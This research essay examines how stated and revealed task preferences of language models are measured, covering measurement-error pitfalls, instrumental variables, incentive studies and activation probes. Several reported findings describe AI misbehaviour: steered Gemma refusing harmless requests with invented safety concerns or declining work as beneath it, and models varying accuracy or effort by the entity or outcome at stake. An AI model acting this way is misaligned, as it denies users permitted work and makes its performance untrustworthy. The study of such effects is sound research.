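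Both sets of results could be correct. Eleos tested intermediate snapshots, whereas Anthropic's evaluations used the final one unless the card specifies otherwise, and preferences can change during training. The task pools probably differed too. Anthropic's included open-ended invitations to build imaginary worlds, and a model could strongly prefer those but still be indifferent between a simple spreadsheet and a moderately complex one. We can't tell which explanation is right without Eleos's tasks and prompts. A direct test would run both sets of prompts on the same tasks and snapshot.

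### Weak preferences or inaccurate reports

When reports fail to predict choices among nonharmful tasks, the model may be misreporting its preferences, or it may have hardly any to report. The HHH-dominance hypothesis favours the second explanation, and the pattern in the deviations doesn't rule it out. If a model chose between nonharmful tasks almost at random but had learned to say it likes creative work, its reports would differ from its choices in a consistent way, and that pattern would come entirely from the reports.

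To decide between these explanations, the researcher needs to know how reliable the residuals are. Noise stays in the scores when harmlessness comes out, so it makes up a larger share of what remains. If the scores have reliability ρ and harmlessness accounts for a share R² of their variance, then, as long as the harm labels themselves are accurate,

reliability of the residuals = (ρ − R²) / (1 − R²)

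A reliability of 0.90 would usually count as excellent, but if harmlessness predicts the scores with an R² of 0.7225, the residuals have a reliability of 0.64. If the scores have a reliability of 0.80, the residuals' reliability is only 0.28. "Largely consistent" reports over a pool with many harmful tasks could therefore be quite inconsistent among the nonharmful ones. A split-half test would show this if the researcher removed the effect of harmlessness from each half separately.

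For the same reason, choices that features explain poorly don't necessarily reflect rich preferences of some other kind. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) predicted models' choices between travel options from the options' features, and the share of variance explained varied widely between models. It was generally higher for bigger models, and the study suggests that the smaller ones may answer more randomly. The study averaged its results over both option orders because every model it tested also had a bias towards either A or B.

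If the choice residuals are unreliable, no report could predict them well, and the HHH-dominance hypothesis gains support. If the choice and report residuals are both reliable but barely correlate, the model has stable preferences among nonharmful tasks but describes them badly. Eleos's summary covers the consistency of the reports but not of the choices.

Results from other models suggest that preferences among nonharmful tasks can be strong, so calling them "rounding errors" seems to go too far. Wang and colleagues screened their Quora questions for harm and still typically found gaps of more than 600 Elo points between a model's favourite and least favourite categories. Some of this difference reflects how helpful an answer could be, which the hypothesis allows for, but helpfulness can hardly explain why models preferred leisure questions to requests to troubleshoot a problem.

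A partial correlation can remove only the features that someone has thought to label. One way around this is to remove another model's reports as well. The median correlation between two models' rankings of question categories in Wang and colleagues' experiment was 0.79, so a model's report could predict its own choices simply because most models like the same things. Suppose a model's reports correlate at 0.60 with its choices, a second model's reports correlate at 0.55 with those same choices, and the two sets of reports correlate at 0.80. The partial correlation of the first model's reports with its own choices is then

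(0.60 − 0.55 × 0.80) / √[(1 − 0.55²)(1 − 0.80²)] ≈ 0.32

A value clearly above zero would suggest that the model's reports contain information about its choices that the second model's reports lack. Studies of introspection similarly test whether a model has information about itself that another model couldn't have.

Much of the data for such an analysis is already available. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) had models choose between tasks in 1,500 fixed pairs and stopped each reply just before the work began. In separate conversations, the models did the tasks one at a time and then reported how motivated they had been. A researcher who labeled the tasks by feature could remove the effects of those features from both measures and correlate the residuals. But the models chose before doing the tasks and reported their motivation afterward, so the reports may reflect how the work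 went. A low partial correlation therefore wouldn't necessarily mean that a model had misreported its preference. Eleos treats when and why reported and revealed preferences diverge as an open question, and MATS's *Dillon Plunkett*, a page for fellows who want to work with Eleos's chief scientist, lists it among its example research questions.

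## What the residual method assumes

Suppose a researcher predicts a model's choices from its reports and finds that creative tasks have positive residuals. To conclude that the model chooses creative tasks more readily than it reports liking them, she must make several assumptions. One of these, that the stated scores contain no measurement error, is false in practice.

### A false gap from noise in the reports

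An invented example shows what the error does. Let each task have one true preference t, with a variance of 1 across tasks, which governs both the model's reports and its choices. The researcher measures each with independent noise of variance 0.25:

s = t + e_s

c = t + e_c

Reports and choices express the same preference, so there is no gap to find. Both sets of scores have a reliability of 1/1.25 = 0.8. When the researcher predicts choices from reports, the slope is

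b = Cov(s, c) / Var(s) = 1 / 1.25 = 0.8

With noiseless reports it would have been 1. Because a fifth of the variance in the reports is noise, the regression discounts every report by a fifth, and the residual keeps a fifth of the true preference:

v = c − 0.8s = 0.2t + e_c − 0.8e_s

Now let creativity, x, also have a variance of 1 and correlate at 0.5 with the true preference. Then

Cov(v, x) = 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1

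Var(v) = 0.04 + 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.45

r_vx = 0.1 / √0.45 ≈ 0.15

Noise in the reports is the only reason the model seems to choose creative tasks more than it reports liking them. Noise in the choices makes the residuals less precise but doesn't give them a pattern.

A correlation of 0.15 could easily be chance with 100 tasks, but with 3,600 it is about nine standard errors from zero, so a larger pool makes the false finding look more secure. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, show that this happens in general when a regression controls for a noisy variable. In one of their settings, with 300 observations and a reliability of 0.8, the regression finds a nonexistent effect 9% of the time instead of the nominal 5%. In another, with 30,000 observations and weaker correlations, the rate is 25%. They also found that the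 error rate usually peaks at reliabilities between 0.3 and 0.7. It is lower when reliability is very low because very noisy scores make any effect hard to detect.

### Predicting in the other direction

If the researcher predicts reports from choices, the apparent finding reverses, as it did for the harmless tasks in the earlier four-task example. The slope is again 0.8 and creativity again correlates at 0.15 with the residuals, but now the model seems to favor creative tasks more in its reports than in its choices.

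Economists encountered this problem in studies of pay discrimination. The usual regression compares the salaries of equally qualified men and women, while reverse regression compares the qualifications of equally paid men and women. In some data, men earned more than equally qualified women, which suggested discrimination against women, but they were also more qualified than equally paid women, which suggested discrimination against men. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, the two methods are guaranteed to agree only if qualifications and sex determine salary exactly.

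Goldberger's *Reverse Regression and Salary Discrimination* works out which statistical models justify the reverse method. According to a summary on MIT OpenCourseWare, when the measured qualifications contain error, the usual regression overstates discrimination and the reverse one understates it, so the true figure lies between them. In the creativity example, the usual regression adds 0.125 to the choice score for each unit of creativity at equal reports. The reverse regression, rearranged to predict choices, subtracts about 0.17. The true effect, zero, lies between these figures. If both had been positive, noise of this kind couldn't have explained the gap.

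The midpoint isn't a safe estimate, though, because Goldberger also describes a model in which the usual regression can be right while the reverse one is biased. A conflict between the two directions shows only that the answer depends on how the noise entered the scores.

Eleos found that Claude Mythos Preview reports liking creative tasks more than it chooses them. Assuming the model does like creative tasks, this artefact could explain the finding if Eleos predicted reports from choices, but not if it predicted choices from reports.

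### Correcting for noise

Collecting more answers would reduce the false correlation but not eliminate it. Four times as many comparisons for both reports and choices would raise both reliabilities in the example from 0.8 to about 0.94. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* found a correlation of that size between a set of fitted task scores and three replications with different random seeds. But the false correlation would fall only from 0.15 to 0.08, because the residuals would shrink too, and with 3,600 tasks it would still be five standard errors from zero.

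Repetition is more useful as a way to find out how large the noise is, because the researcher can then subtract it. Chen, Gu and Kwon (2025), in *Empirical Bayes shrinkage (mostly) does not correct the measurement error in regression*, recommend the classical formula:

b = Cov(s, c) / [Var(s) − average squared standard error of s]

In the example this gives 1/(1.25 − 0.25) = 1. The residual is then c − s = e_c − e_s, which is unrelated to creativity. The formula assumes that the noise in the reports doesn't also affect the choices, and that the standard errors include all the relevant noise. A standard error from a Bradley-Terry fit, for example, covers the randomness of the answers but not the effect of the wording.

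#### Using half the reports to correct the other half

Another method uses an instrumental variable, a second variable that is related to the true predictor but not to its measurement error. (This has nothing to do with "instrument" in the sense of a way of eliciting preferences.) The researcher splits the stated comparisons at random and fits separate scores, s_A and s_B, to the two halves. Each half has twice the noise variance, 0.5, so an ordinary regression on s_A would give a slope of only 1/1.5, or 0.67. With s_B as the instrumental variable, the slope is

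b = Cov(s_B, c) / Cov(s_B, s_A) = 1 / 1 = 1

The noise drops out because the errors in the two halves are unrelated. To test for a gap in creative tasks, the researcher first predicts s_A from s_B and creativity, then regresses the choices on that prediction and creativity. In the example, the coefficient on creativity is now zero. She can also swap the halves and average the two results to use all the data.

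*One Instrument to Rule Them All* (2021) requires the error in the predictor to be unrelated to the true score, the other variables and anything else that affects the outcome. If these conditions hold and the predictor is reasonably reliable, the usual standard errors should cause few problems. *Achieving Reliable Causal Inference with Data-Mined Variables* (2020) warns that researchers often can't test whether an instrumental variable affects the outcome only through the predictor, and have to argue that it does.

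Splitting one set of reports removes only the noise that differs between the halves. If the wording of the question contributes 0.15 of the 0.25 noise variance, both halves share that error. The slope in the example is then 1/1.15, or 0.87, so some of the false gap remains. Hung found that most differences between models depend on the type of question, so shared error of this kind may be large.

A different type of question would avoid the shared error, but it has to measure the same preference. Hung's forced choices and numerical ramp correlated at about 0.01, so either would be nearly useless as an instrumental variable for the other. Two quite different wordings of a forced choice may be the best compromise. Dong and Millimet (2023) point out in *Embrace the Noise* that instrumental-variable estimates are also biased, although the bias disappears as the sample grows, and that ignoring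 the error is sometimes acceptable. With a few dozen tasks, both the ordinary and the corrected estimate are worth reporting.

#### Fitting one latent preference

A latent-variable model treats the true preference as something unobserved that the reports and the choices both measure. Birnbaum (1985) used one for salaries, with the quality of someone's work as the latent variable. Applied to preferences, if λ_s, λ_c and λ_x are the correlations of reports, choices and creativity with the true preference, and there is no gap, then

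r_sc = λ_s λ_c

r_sx = λ_s λ_x

r_cx = λ_c λ_x

Dividing the third equation by the second gives r_cx / r_sx = λ_c / λ_s, which depends only on how reliable the two sets of scores are. If both sets are equally reliable, creativity should correlate equally with reports and choices. In the example, both correlations are 0.45. This check uses no residuals, so it doesn't require choosing which score to predict from the other.

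Westfall and Yarkoni tested the approach on 604 people who had filled in two personality questionnaires. Both questionnaires measure extraversion, conscientiousness and openness, and personality researchers consider these essentially the same traits in each. But in ordinary regressions, the two versions of a trait often seemed to contribute separately to predicting what people did, such as borrowing money or playing chess. Those separate contributions almost disappeared when they modeled the traits as latent variables.

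They could estimate the noise because each questionnaire had many items. For a trait with only one measurement, they recommend assuming a range of reliabilities and checking how much the conclusion changes. Researchers can do the same with published preference scores. If a gap disappears when the assumed reliability of the reports drops from 1 to 0.9, it deserves little weight.

A researcher with the raw answers can skip the separate scores and fit everything at once. Leaving position bias aside, such a model could be

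reports: ln[P(i over j) / P(j over i)] = t_i − t_j

choices: ln[P(i over j) / P(j over i)] = k[(t_i + δx_i + u_i) − (t_j + δx_j + u_j)]

Here δ is the gap associated with creativity and u_i is the rest of task i's gap. The constant k allows choices to be more or less random than reports, so that a difference in randomness isn't mistaken for a difference in preference. If only a few comparisons determine t_i, the estimate of δ is less certain. The model must allow creative tasks to have a higher average t, or it will pull their estimated preferences towards the overall average and recreate the false gap.

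### Missing and mislabelled features

Noise in the reports can create a false gap, and noise in the feature labels can create false agreement. Suppose reports and choices each correlate at 0.85 with true harmlessness and have nothing else in common. Their correlation is 0.85², or about 0.72, and their partial correlation given harmlessness is zero. If the researcher has only labels with a reliability of 0.8, each set of scores correlates with the labels at 0.85 × √0.8 ≈ 0.76, and the partial correlation becomes

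(0.7225 − 0.578) / (1 − 0.578) ≈ 0.34

A reader would take this as evidence that the reports predict choices among equally harmless tasks. Westfall and Yarkoni give a similar example in which hot weather makes people buy ice cream and go swimming, so ice cream sales correlate with pool drownings (r = 0.49 in simulated data). Controlling for recorded temperature removes the correlation, but controlling for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which have a reliability of 0.40, only reduces it to 0.33.

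*The Role of Measured Covariates in Assessing Sensitivity to Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) shows that when a study controls for a noisy label, the estimated effect of a feature is more vulnerable to bias if the feature and the label are strongly related. The bias also depends on how noisy the label is and how strongly the unmeasured influence it stands in for affects the outcome. For example, if a study controls for a judge model's rating of helpfulness, the estimated effect of difficulty will be more vulnerable to bias when difficult tasks also tend to have high helpfulness ratings.

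Labels from two judges that make independent mistakes would help, because one set can serve as an instrumental variable for the other. But judges trained on similar text may well make the same mistakes, and then their agreement overstates the accuracy of the labels. Comparing the labels with human ratings for a sample of the tasks could show by how much.

An unlabelled feature is harder to deal with. *Outcome-wide longitudinal designs for causal inference* (2018) suggests leaving out the measured features one at a time. If the set is rich enough, dropping even an important feature changes the result little, because the others largely stand in for it. They may also stand in for a feature that nobody measured. The test can mislead if all the labels describe the content of a task and the missing feature is the length of its answer. The paper therefore also recommends a sensitivity analysis to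 calculate how strongly an unmeasured feature would have to affect the results to explain them away.

### Removing the preference itself

The residual method removes harmfulness from both scores as a nuisance variable, but harmfulness may be the model's reason for choosing. Suppose a model reports that it would rather not write scam emails because they hurt people, and declines to write them for that reason. Its report is accurate, but the regression removes the part of the scores that shows this. If the partial correlation is then zero, the reports contain no information beyond harmfulness, but they can still be accurate.

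*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) compared a full predictive model of human judgements with a list of explicit criteria. To rule out superficial explanations, it removed everything in the full model's predictions that was linearly related to nuisance features such as length. But a longer story can also be a better one, so this removed some real quality too. On creative writing, the full model still scored 0.738 afterwards (0.5 is chance), compared with 0.668 for the criteria. In ten of the 13 tasks, it fell to the level of the criteria or below, and the study treats those results as uninformative because the removal may have taken out too much. Similarly, agreement in preference scores is good evidence if it remains after an accurately measured feature is removed, but if it disappears, it may still have been real.

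Epidemiologists call controlling for a variable on the path from cause to effect overadjustment. *Not always towards the null* shows how this removes part of the effect from the estimate. Suppose computer-security tasks are more often harmful, and the model avoids them for that reason. A regression without harmfulness estimates the model's overall tendency to avoid security tasks, while adding harmfulness estimates any aversion to the subject that remains after accounting for harm. *The curse of dimensionality*, a study of childhood diarrhoea in Kenya, recommends separate regressions when two questions need different controls. Studies of models should report associations both with and without the other features, as *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) does when comparing people's stated priorities with what they reward in AI responses.

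Controlling for a consequence of two variables can also create a correlation between them. A model may refuse a task because the task is harmful or because the model dislikes it for other reasons. If the researcher discards every refusal, the harmful tasks that remain will tend to be those the model finds unusually attractive in other respects. Harmfulness and attractiveness in those other respects may then be positively correlated among the remaining tasks, even if they were unrelated in the full pool.

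### Curved relationships

Residuals from a straight line also reflect any curve in the relationship between stated and revealed scores. Suppose five tasks have stated scores of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 and revealed scores of −5, −1, 1, 2 and 3. The order is the same in both, but the model avoids the worst task especially strongly. The best straight line has a slope of 1.9, and the residuals are −1.2, 0.9, 1.0, 0.1 and −0.8. If the middle tasks involve spreadsheets, the model will seem to choose spreadsheets more than it reports liking them.

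Anthropic found that win rates rose with task difficulty and then fell for the hardest tasks, so a straight-line adjustment would leave much of the effect of difficulty in the residuals. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* gives a measured example from predicting which papers a machine-learning conference accepted. The nuisance features alone scored 0.690 when the fit allowed curves, while the full model scored only 0.654 after a straight-line adjustment for those features.

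The researcher should plot choices against reports and fit a smooth curve where the plot bends. Dividing the tasks into "liked" and "disliked" works less well because noise puts many tasks near the cutoff on the wrong side. Chen and colleagues show that estimating the effect of a sharp cutoff on a true score from noisy measurements can require enormous samples unless one makes strong assumptions about the scores.

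### Scores that share comparisons

Ordinary standard errors assume that each task is an independent observation. Preference scores aren't independent, because each comparison raises one task's score and lowers another's. Tasks from the same template are also likely to have similar gaps, so sixty versions of one sorting task may provide little more evidence about sorting than a single version.

Bootstrapping can take both into account. The researcher draws tasks at random with replacement, redraws the answers within each pair, refits all the scores, and repeats the entire analysis about a thousand times. If a draw includes one task twice and another three times, each comparison between them counts six times. When tasks come in families, she should draw whole families. For Wang and colleagues' 200 questions, each compared only with the nine others that shared its number, she should draw whole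 groups of ten. The spread of the results shows how much the finding depends on which tasks and answers happened to be in the study.

The errors in reports and choices can also be correlated. Chen and colleagues give the example of a study that estimates teachers' quality from pupils' test scores and relates it to the same pupils' later success. An unusually able class would raise both figures. Similarly, if a researcher uses the same pairs in the same order for reports and choices, odd wording in a pair can affect both scores. In the noise example, a covariance of 0.1 between the two errors would raise the slope from 0.8 to 0.88 and make the reports look better than they are. Using separate sets of pairs, or at least independently randomised orders, reduces this problem.

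### Shrunken scores

Preference scores are often shrunk towards the average before the regression. The penalty that Wang and colleagues used does this, and some economists deliberately shrink noisy scores because they believe that doing so corrects the regression for measurement error. Chen and colleagues show that shrinkage makes this correction only under restrictive conditions. One condition is that the amount of shrinkage is unrelated to the outcome once the true score is known. This is doubtful for tasks, because those that lose nearly every comparison usually have the noisiest scores.

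Shrinkage doesn't help with residuals, even when every score is equally noisy. In the example, the standard method multiplies each report by 0.8, and the slope on the shrunken reports is 1, the correct value. But the residual is still c − 0.8s, and it still correlates at 0.15 with creativity.

A penalty can create a gap by itself if one condition has more data. Suppose a model always prefers a poem to a scam email, and the researcher collects ten reports and a hundred choices. The earlier penalty of 0.1 then gives odds of about 29 to 1 for the reports and 190 to 1 for the choices, so the preference looks more than 300 Elo points stronger in the choices. The researcher can avoid this by collecting equal numbers of answers in both conditions or by fitting the joint model above.

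Another response is to leave out the least certain scores. When Gilg and colleagues listed the tasks that each persona liked most and least, they included only tasks whose scores were more certain than that persona's median, to exclude extreme scores produced by the fitting. This is sensible for a list of examples, but in a correlation it could discard most of the harmful tasks and change what the correlation measures.

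### Testing many features

Wang and colleagues' 15 features have 48 levels in total, which gives 33 comparisons with the features' reference levels. If 33 independent features had no relation to the residuals, testing each at the 5% level would produce at least one significant result about 82% of the time. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* used the Holm correction for a set of 12 tests. The correction compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/12, the next with 0.05/11 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. The study also checked its p-values for several features by simulating data in which the tested effect was absent.

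These corrections protect against chance but not against bias. The false correlation of 0.15 in a pool of 3,600 tasks would easily pass the Holm test and would reappear in a new set of tasks with the same noise. Researchers therefore have to deal with measurement error before counting significant features.

### What a study should report

To make its residuals interpretable, a study should report:

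- the reliability of the stated and revealed scores within the pool it analyses, and whether that covers only repeated answers or also changes of wording and question type;
- the results of predicting in both directions, and an estimate that allows for noise in the predictor;
- each feature's plain correlations with reports and choices, and the results before and after its removal;
- who or what labelled the features, and how accurate the labels are;
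- plots of choices against reports and of both against the main features;
- the number of comparisons per task in each condition, and any penalty on extreme scores;
- intervals from resampling both tasks and comparisons;
- every feature it tested, including those it later dropped.

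## Whether measured preferences predict anything outside the choice

Two forced-choice measurements can agree because they share a format. In both, the model reads two short descriptions and names one, so any habit the format brings out, such as naming whichever option sounds worthier, raises the agreement. Hung's results fit this pattern, since forced choice agreed closely with self-prediction but hardly at all with the numerical ramp.

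Suppose that 20% of the variance in each of two sets of scores comes from a preference that also affects the model's other behaviour, 60% comes from a habit specific to forced choices, and 20% is noise. The two sets then correlate at 0.8. A behaviour that depended only on the preference would correlate with either set at √0.2, or about 0.45. The two sets would also correlate at 0.8 if the preference accounted for the whole 80%. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to compare the scores with something other than forced choices, such as refusals, the quality of the model's work, or its internal activity.

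### Advice, refusals and accuracy

Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. They had five frontier models, labelled A to E, compare 72 possible recipients of donations in pairs. The models chose which entity in each pair "has the most positive impact on the world", five times per pair, and the researchers turned the answers into Elo scores. In separate conversations, they then tested whether these stated preferences predicted three kinds of behaviour. The table gives the Spearman correlations. A positive value means that the model treated preferred entities better.

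| Behaviour | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on which of two entities to donate to | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Division of $100,000 among 36 entities | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Fewer refusals to give donation advice | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| Accuracy when a correct answer earns a donation | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.64 | −0.24 | −0.10 |
| Fewer refusals to answer those questions | No refusals | No refusals | 0.69 | −0.54 | 0.23 |

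The donation advice has the highest correlations but is the weakest test, because it is another forced choice and its question is nearly the same as the original. Anyone who thinks one recipient does more good will usually recommend it. Dividing $100,000 is a different format, but the prompt told the model to give more to "more useful" entities, which again requires a judgement of impact.

Refusals are better evidence because a model that declines to answer isn't ranking anything. For most of the study, Slama and colleagues used prompts that made the models begin with a compliant phrase. To measure refusals, they removed that phrase and repeated each question until they got a valid answer, up to 100 times. All five models needed more attempts when the question involved entities they preferred less. When an entity's score was one standard deviation higher, Model A needed only about 0.3 fewer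 attempts, while Model D needed 15 to 20 fewer.

Political controversy could still explain both the scores and the refusals. If some entities are politically contested, a model may rate their impact lower and also be more reluctant to recommend them. The reasons models gave for refusing fit this explanation. In Models C, D and E, appeals to neutrality made up 27–30% of refusals for the least preferred quarter of entities, but only 1–2% for the most preferred quarter. A researcher could rate how controversial each entity is, control for that rating in both measures, and check whether the scores and refusals still correlate.

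In the accuracy test, the models answered yes-or-no questions about short passages from the BoolQ benchmark. The user claimed to be in a competition and promised to donate the $1,000 prize to a named entity if the answer was correct. The questions were the same for every entity. Models B and C were more accurate for entities they preferred, but the effect was tiny. Model C's accuracy rose from 88.9% for its least preferred entities to 89.5% for its most preferred, or about 64 more correct answers out of 9,427. The rank correlation between its preferences and accuracy was still 0.64, because rank correlation measures how consistently accuracy rises with preference rather than how much, and averaging over thousands of questions makes even a very small trend consistent.

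Model D tended to answer less accurately for entities it preferred. This effect was not statistically significant on the main set of questions, but it was on a second set of 3,270. Model D's stated preferences also predicted its refusals in opposite directions on two tasks. It refused to answer questions for preferred entities more often but refused donation advice for them less often. Slama and colleagues had decided in advance that an accuracy effect in two of the five models would count as weak evidence that preferences affect performance.

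They also tried longer tasks that require tools. Each model worked for its five most and five least preferred entities on 53 questions from GAIA, which can involve web searches and short calculations, and on 16 hacking challenges from Cybench. They found no significant differences. But if about half the runs succeeded, and we treat the runs as independent, the margin of error on the difference would be about 4 percentage points for GAIA and 7 for Cybench, so an effect the size of Model C's on BoolQ would not have shown up.

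### Offering a model an outcome it prefers

Zhou and Ackerman tested incentives more directly, using the preference scores they had fitted for seven models in four domains. They told each model that it was entering a piece of writing in a competition and that, if its entry won, a sponsor would fund a specified outcome. The prompt had two versions, which were identical except that the outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking in one and from the bottom third in the other.

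The models wrote essays, grant proposal abstracts, technical incident reports, and translations from Chinese. There were 75 comparisons for each combination of model, task and domain, for a total of 8,400 pairs of texts. Three other models judged each pair in both orders without seeing the promised outcome. Their majority verdict was a tie in more than half of the pairs, which left 3,865 for calculating win rates.

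| Comparison | How often the first version won | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against dispreferred outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Strong appeal for effort against no appeal | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The preferred outcome made no detectable difference overall, or in any of the 28 combinations of model and task. Even at the top of the interval, a model's text for the preferred outcome would win only about three more comparisons than it lost in every hundred, ties included.

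In the three domains about saving lives, the scores rose almost perfectly with the number saved, so many of the comparisons offered far more lives on one side than on the other. The models still wrote no better, so the result is not limited to odd preferences, such as ranking one nationality above another, which a model could express in a choice without caring about them.

The other rows of the table are there to show that the experiment could have detected an effect. An appeal for effort improved the writing in 25 of the 28 combinations. It made the incident reports about 66 words longer on average, whereas the preferred outcomes made them less than two words longer. The judges tended to favour longer texts, but a separate model, also unaware of the conditions, found that the essays written after an appeal for effort had deeper arguments, even after an adjustment for word count.

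Zhou and Ackerman also checked whether the models were already doing their best. Texts written for preferred outcomes won 48.6% of comparisons with texts written under the ordinary prompt. The appeal for effort had easily beaten that same prompt, so the models had room to improve. Letting them reason before writing their essays didn't help either. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the models solved 57.7% with a preferred outcome at stake, 59.5% with a dispreferred one and 57.3% with none.

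### Whether the competition hides the incentive

A model may treat the sponsor as irrelevant background, or may not believe that the sponsor exists. The prompts arguably encourage this by telling the model not to mention the sponsor or the funding and to "focus solely" on the topic. These instructions are a sensible way to keep the judges unaware of the outcome, but they could also lead the model to disregard it.

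Zhou and Ackerman use the comparison with harmful outcomes to show that the models read the sentence stating the outcome and that it could affect how well they wrote. When that sentence stated a harmful outcome in the same kind of prompt, the models' writing got worse, even after the researchers had excluded outright refusals.

This answers the objection that the models overlook the outcome, but it is less convincing against the objection that they don't believe the outcome will happen. Developers train models to withhold help from harmful projects, and a model may do so whenever a request mentions one, whether or not it expects the project to happen. Poor work for a harmful cause could be a milder form of refusal, which a model could show without treating the competition as a way to bring anything about.

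Larger differences in preference might still matter. When Zhou and Ackerman divided the pairs into ten groups by the gap between their scores, the preferred side won 57.3% of the time in the group with the largest gaps and 49.6% in the group with the smallest. The win rate did not rise steadily across the groups in between, and the overall trend was not significant. If the higher win rate in the largest-gap group is real, it may reflect aversion to the lower-ranked policy more than attraction to the preferred one. The lowest-ranked policies included a nationwide abortion ban and an expanded death penalty, and a model might write worse for those, as it does for harmful outcomes.

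### When the task itself is more appealing

*Motivation in Large Language Models* seems to support the opposite conclusion. Five older models rated from 0 to 100 how motivated they were to do various tasks, and in separate conversations they were more likely to choose the tasks they had rated higher. The ratings also correlated with another model's assessment of how well they did, at 0.33 for ratings given before the work and 0.41 for ratings given afterwards.

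Unlike Zhou and Ackerman's comparison, this one changes the task along with the preference. The tasks included counting from one to a billion, which a model cannot complete and is unlikely to prefer. A low rating may therefore be a prediction of poor performance. Fifteen broad categories of task accounted for 68% of the variance in the ratings, so a model that had learned which kinds of task it does well could produce much of this correlation without trying harder on the tasks it prefers.

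The study also kept the tasks fixed and added a sentence before them. Promising $1,000 made models more likely to choose a task but didn't consistently improve their work on it. Calling a task futile made models avoid it and lowered the quality of their answers, but the added sentence included the phrase "no point in trying hard", which is close to an instruction to do less. Threatening a loss of money had a stronger effect than promising a gain in every model except Llama. An incentive can therefore sometimes change the work, though models may also just take a threat as a sign that quality matters.

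### Task scores inside the model

A different kind of evidence comes from activations, the numbers that a model computes internally as it reads. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* tested whether the activations for a single task predict how often Gemma-3-27B chooses it. The study first fitted a preference score to each of 10,000 tasks from pairwise choices. It then showed Gemma one task at a time, with no alternative and no question about preference, and recorded the activations x just before the reply. A linear probe is a weighted sum of these numbers,

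predicted score = w · x + b

with the weights w chosen to match the preference scores as closely as possible.

On new tasks, the predictions correlated at 0.86 with scores fitted to a separate set of choices. They also identified the chosen task in 77% of pairs, compared with about 87% for the fitted scores themselves. Gemma's activations therefore contain information about a task's popularity before a second task is presented, so the scores are probably not purely a product of the two-option format.

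The probe could still be detecting features of the task. If Gemma likes mathematics, a probe that detects mathematics will predict its choices well. The study therefore trained the probe on 11 of 12 topics and tested it on the one left out. Its correlation fell only slightly, to 0.82. The same test gave a correlation of 0.63 with activations from Gemma before it was trained as an assistant, and 0.35 with a small model that represents only the meaning of the text.

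That last comparison exaggerated the difference. After a reader objected that the text model was tiny, the study tested a much larger one, which came close to the 0.63. A correlation of 0.63 accounts for about 40% of the variance in the scores, compared with 67% for 0.82, so a good description of the task accounts for more than half as much variance as the probe does. The rest could come from a representation of what Gemma prefers, but training as an assistant may also have taught Gemma to summarise a task better at the point where the activations were recorded. A useful test, suggested in discussion of the study, is to check whether a model's activations predict its own choices better than another model's activations do.

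Gilg and colleagues found stronger evidence by changing what the model should like while keeping the tasks the same. They gave Gemma a character with a ten-sentence biography, and changed one sentence so that the character was either fascinated or bored by a particular subject. In 36 of 40 comparisons, the probe's predicted score shifted more for the task on that subject than for any of the other 49 tasks. A probe that read only the tasks' content could not have produced these shifts. The result leaves open whether the preferences belong to the model or to whichever character it is playing.

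### Changing the score from inside

A probe can predict choices from information that the model doesn't use to make them. To test whether the direction w affects the choice, researchers can steer the model by adding w to the activations for one task's words and subtracting it from those for the other. In the original study, this changed the probability of choosing a task by about 17% among pairs where Gemma's choice varied. A random direction had no such effect. The author called the evidence for a causal role weak.

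Gilg and colleagues later got a far larger effect in the same model. The probability that Gemma chose the steered task went from about 1% to 99% as they varied the strength and sign of the steering. They had searched for the layer where steering worked best, which was layer 23, whereas the probe predicts best at layer 32. They also steered more strongly, by up to 6% of the typical size of the activations. They chose that range after seeing the results, but this can hardly explain such a large change.

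Steering with the probe had no comparable effect in Qwen-3.5-122B, a larger model, even though the probe's predictions correlated with Qwen's preference scores at 0.94, higher than in Gemma. Gilg and colleagues suggest that Qwen's architecture may respond differently to the method. There is good evidence that Gemma's activations help produce its choices, but so far the probe shows only that Qwen's activations predict Qwen's choices.

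Steering also provides a rare link between choices and reports. In the original study, Gemma rated tasks one at a time while being steered with the direction found from its choices. The ratings moved from mostly "bad" to between "neutral" and "good", with a clear effect in two of the three answer formats. Steering changed the ratings when applied just before or during Gemma's reply. It had no noticeable effect on them when applied to the words of the task, which is where steering changes Gemma's choices. The same direction can therefore influence both what Gemma picks and what it reports, apparently at different points in the process.

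"Wanting to do the task" is too simple a description of the direction. Strong negative steering made Gemma refuse harmless requests and invent safety concerns about them. Under strong positive steering, it rated its willingness at 12 out of 10 but also turned down some work as beneath it. Gilg and colleagues also found several unrelated directions that track Gemma's preferences, so they don't claim that this direction is the only one.

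### Emotion concepts and task scores

Anthropic's comparison of task scores with emotion representations has one advantage over a probe trained on choices. If the representation of a concept such as "indifferent" tracks the task scores, the match can't come from fitting it to the choices, because researchers derive these representations from other text. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gilg and colleagues report that 171 of them came from stories written to convey particular emotions. Gilg's probe, however, was trained to predict preferences, so some agreement was guaranteed on the tasks used for training.

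With thousands of tasks, chance is an unlikely explanation even for the largest of many correlations. Plain task features are a more serious one. A request to look up a postcode may activate "indifferent" because the text describes something dull, just as a story about a dull afternoon would. Suppose that "indifferent" correlates at −0.60 with the preference scores, and that difficulty correlates at 0.50 with the scores and at −0.70 with "indifferent". The partial correlation, controlling for difficulty, is

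(−0.60 + 0.70 × 0.50) / √[(1 − 0.70²)(1 − 0.50²)] ≈ −0.40

In this example, difficulty accounts for much of the relationship but not all of it. Anthropic's published correlations don't adjust for features like difficulty. They also don't show that the emotion representations affect the choices. To test that, someone would have to steer the representations during the choice and see whether the model picks different tasks. For now, the correlations mainly help to interpret the scores.

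### What the missing effort counts against

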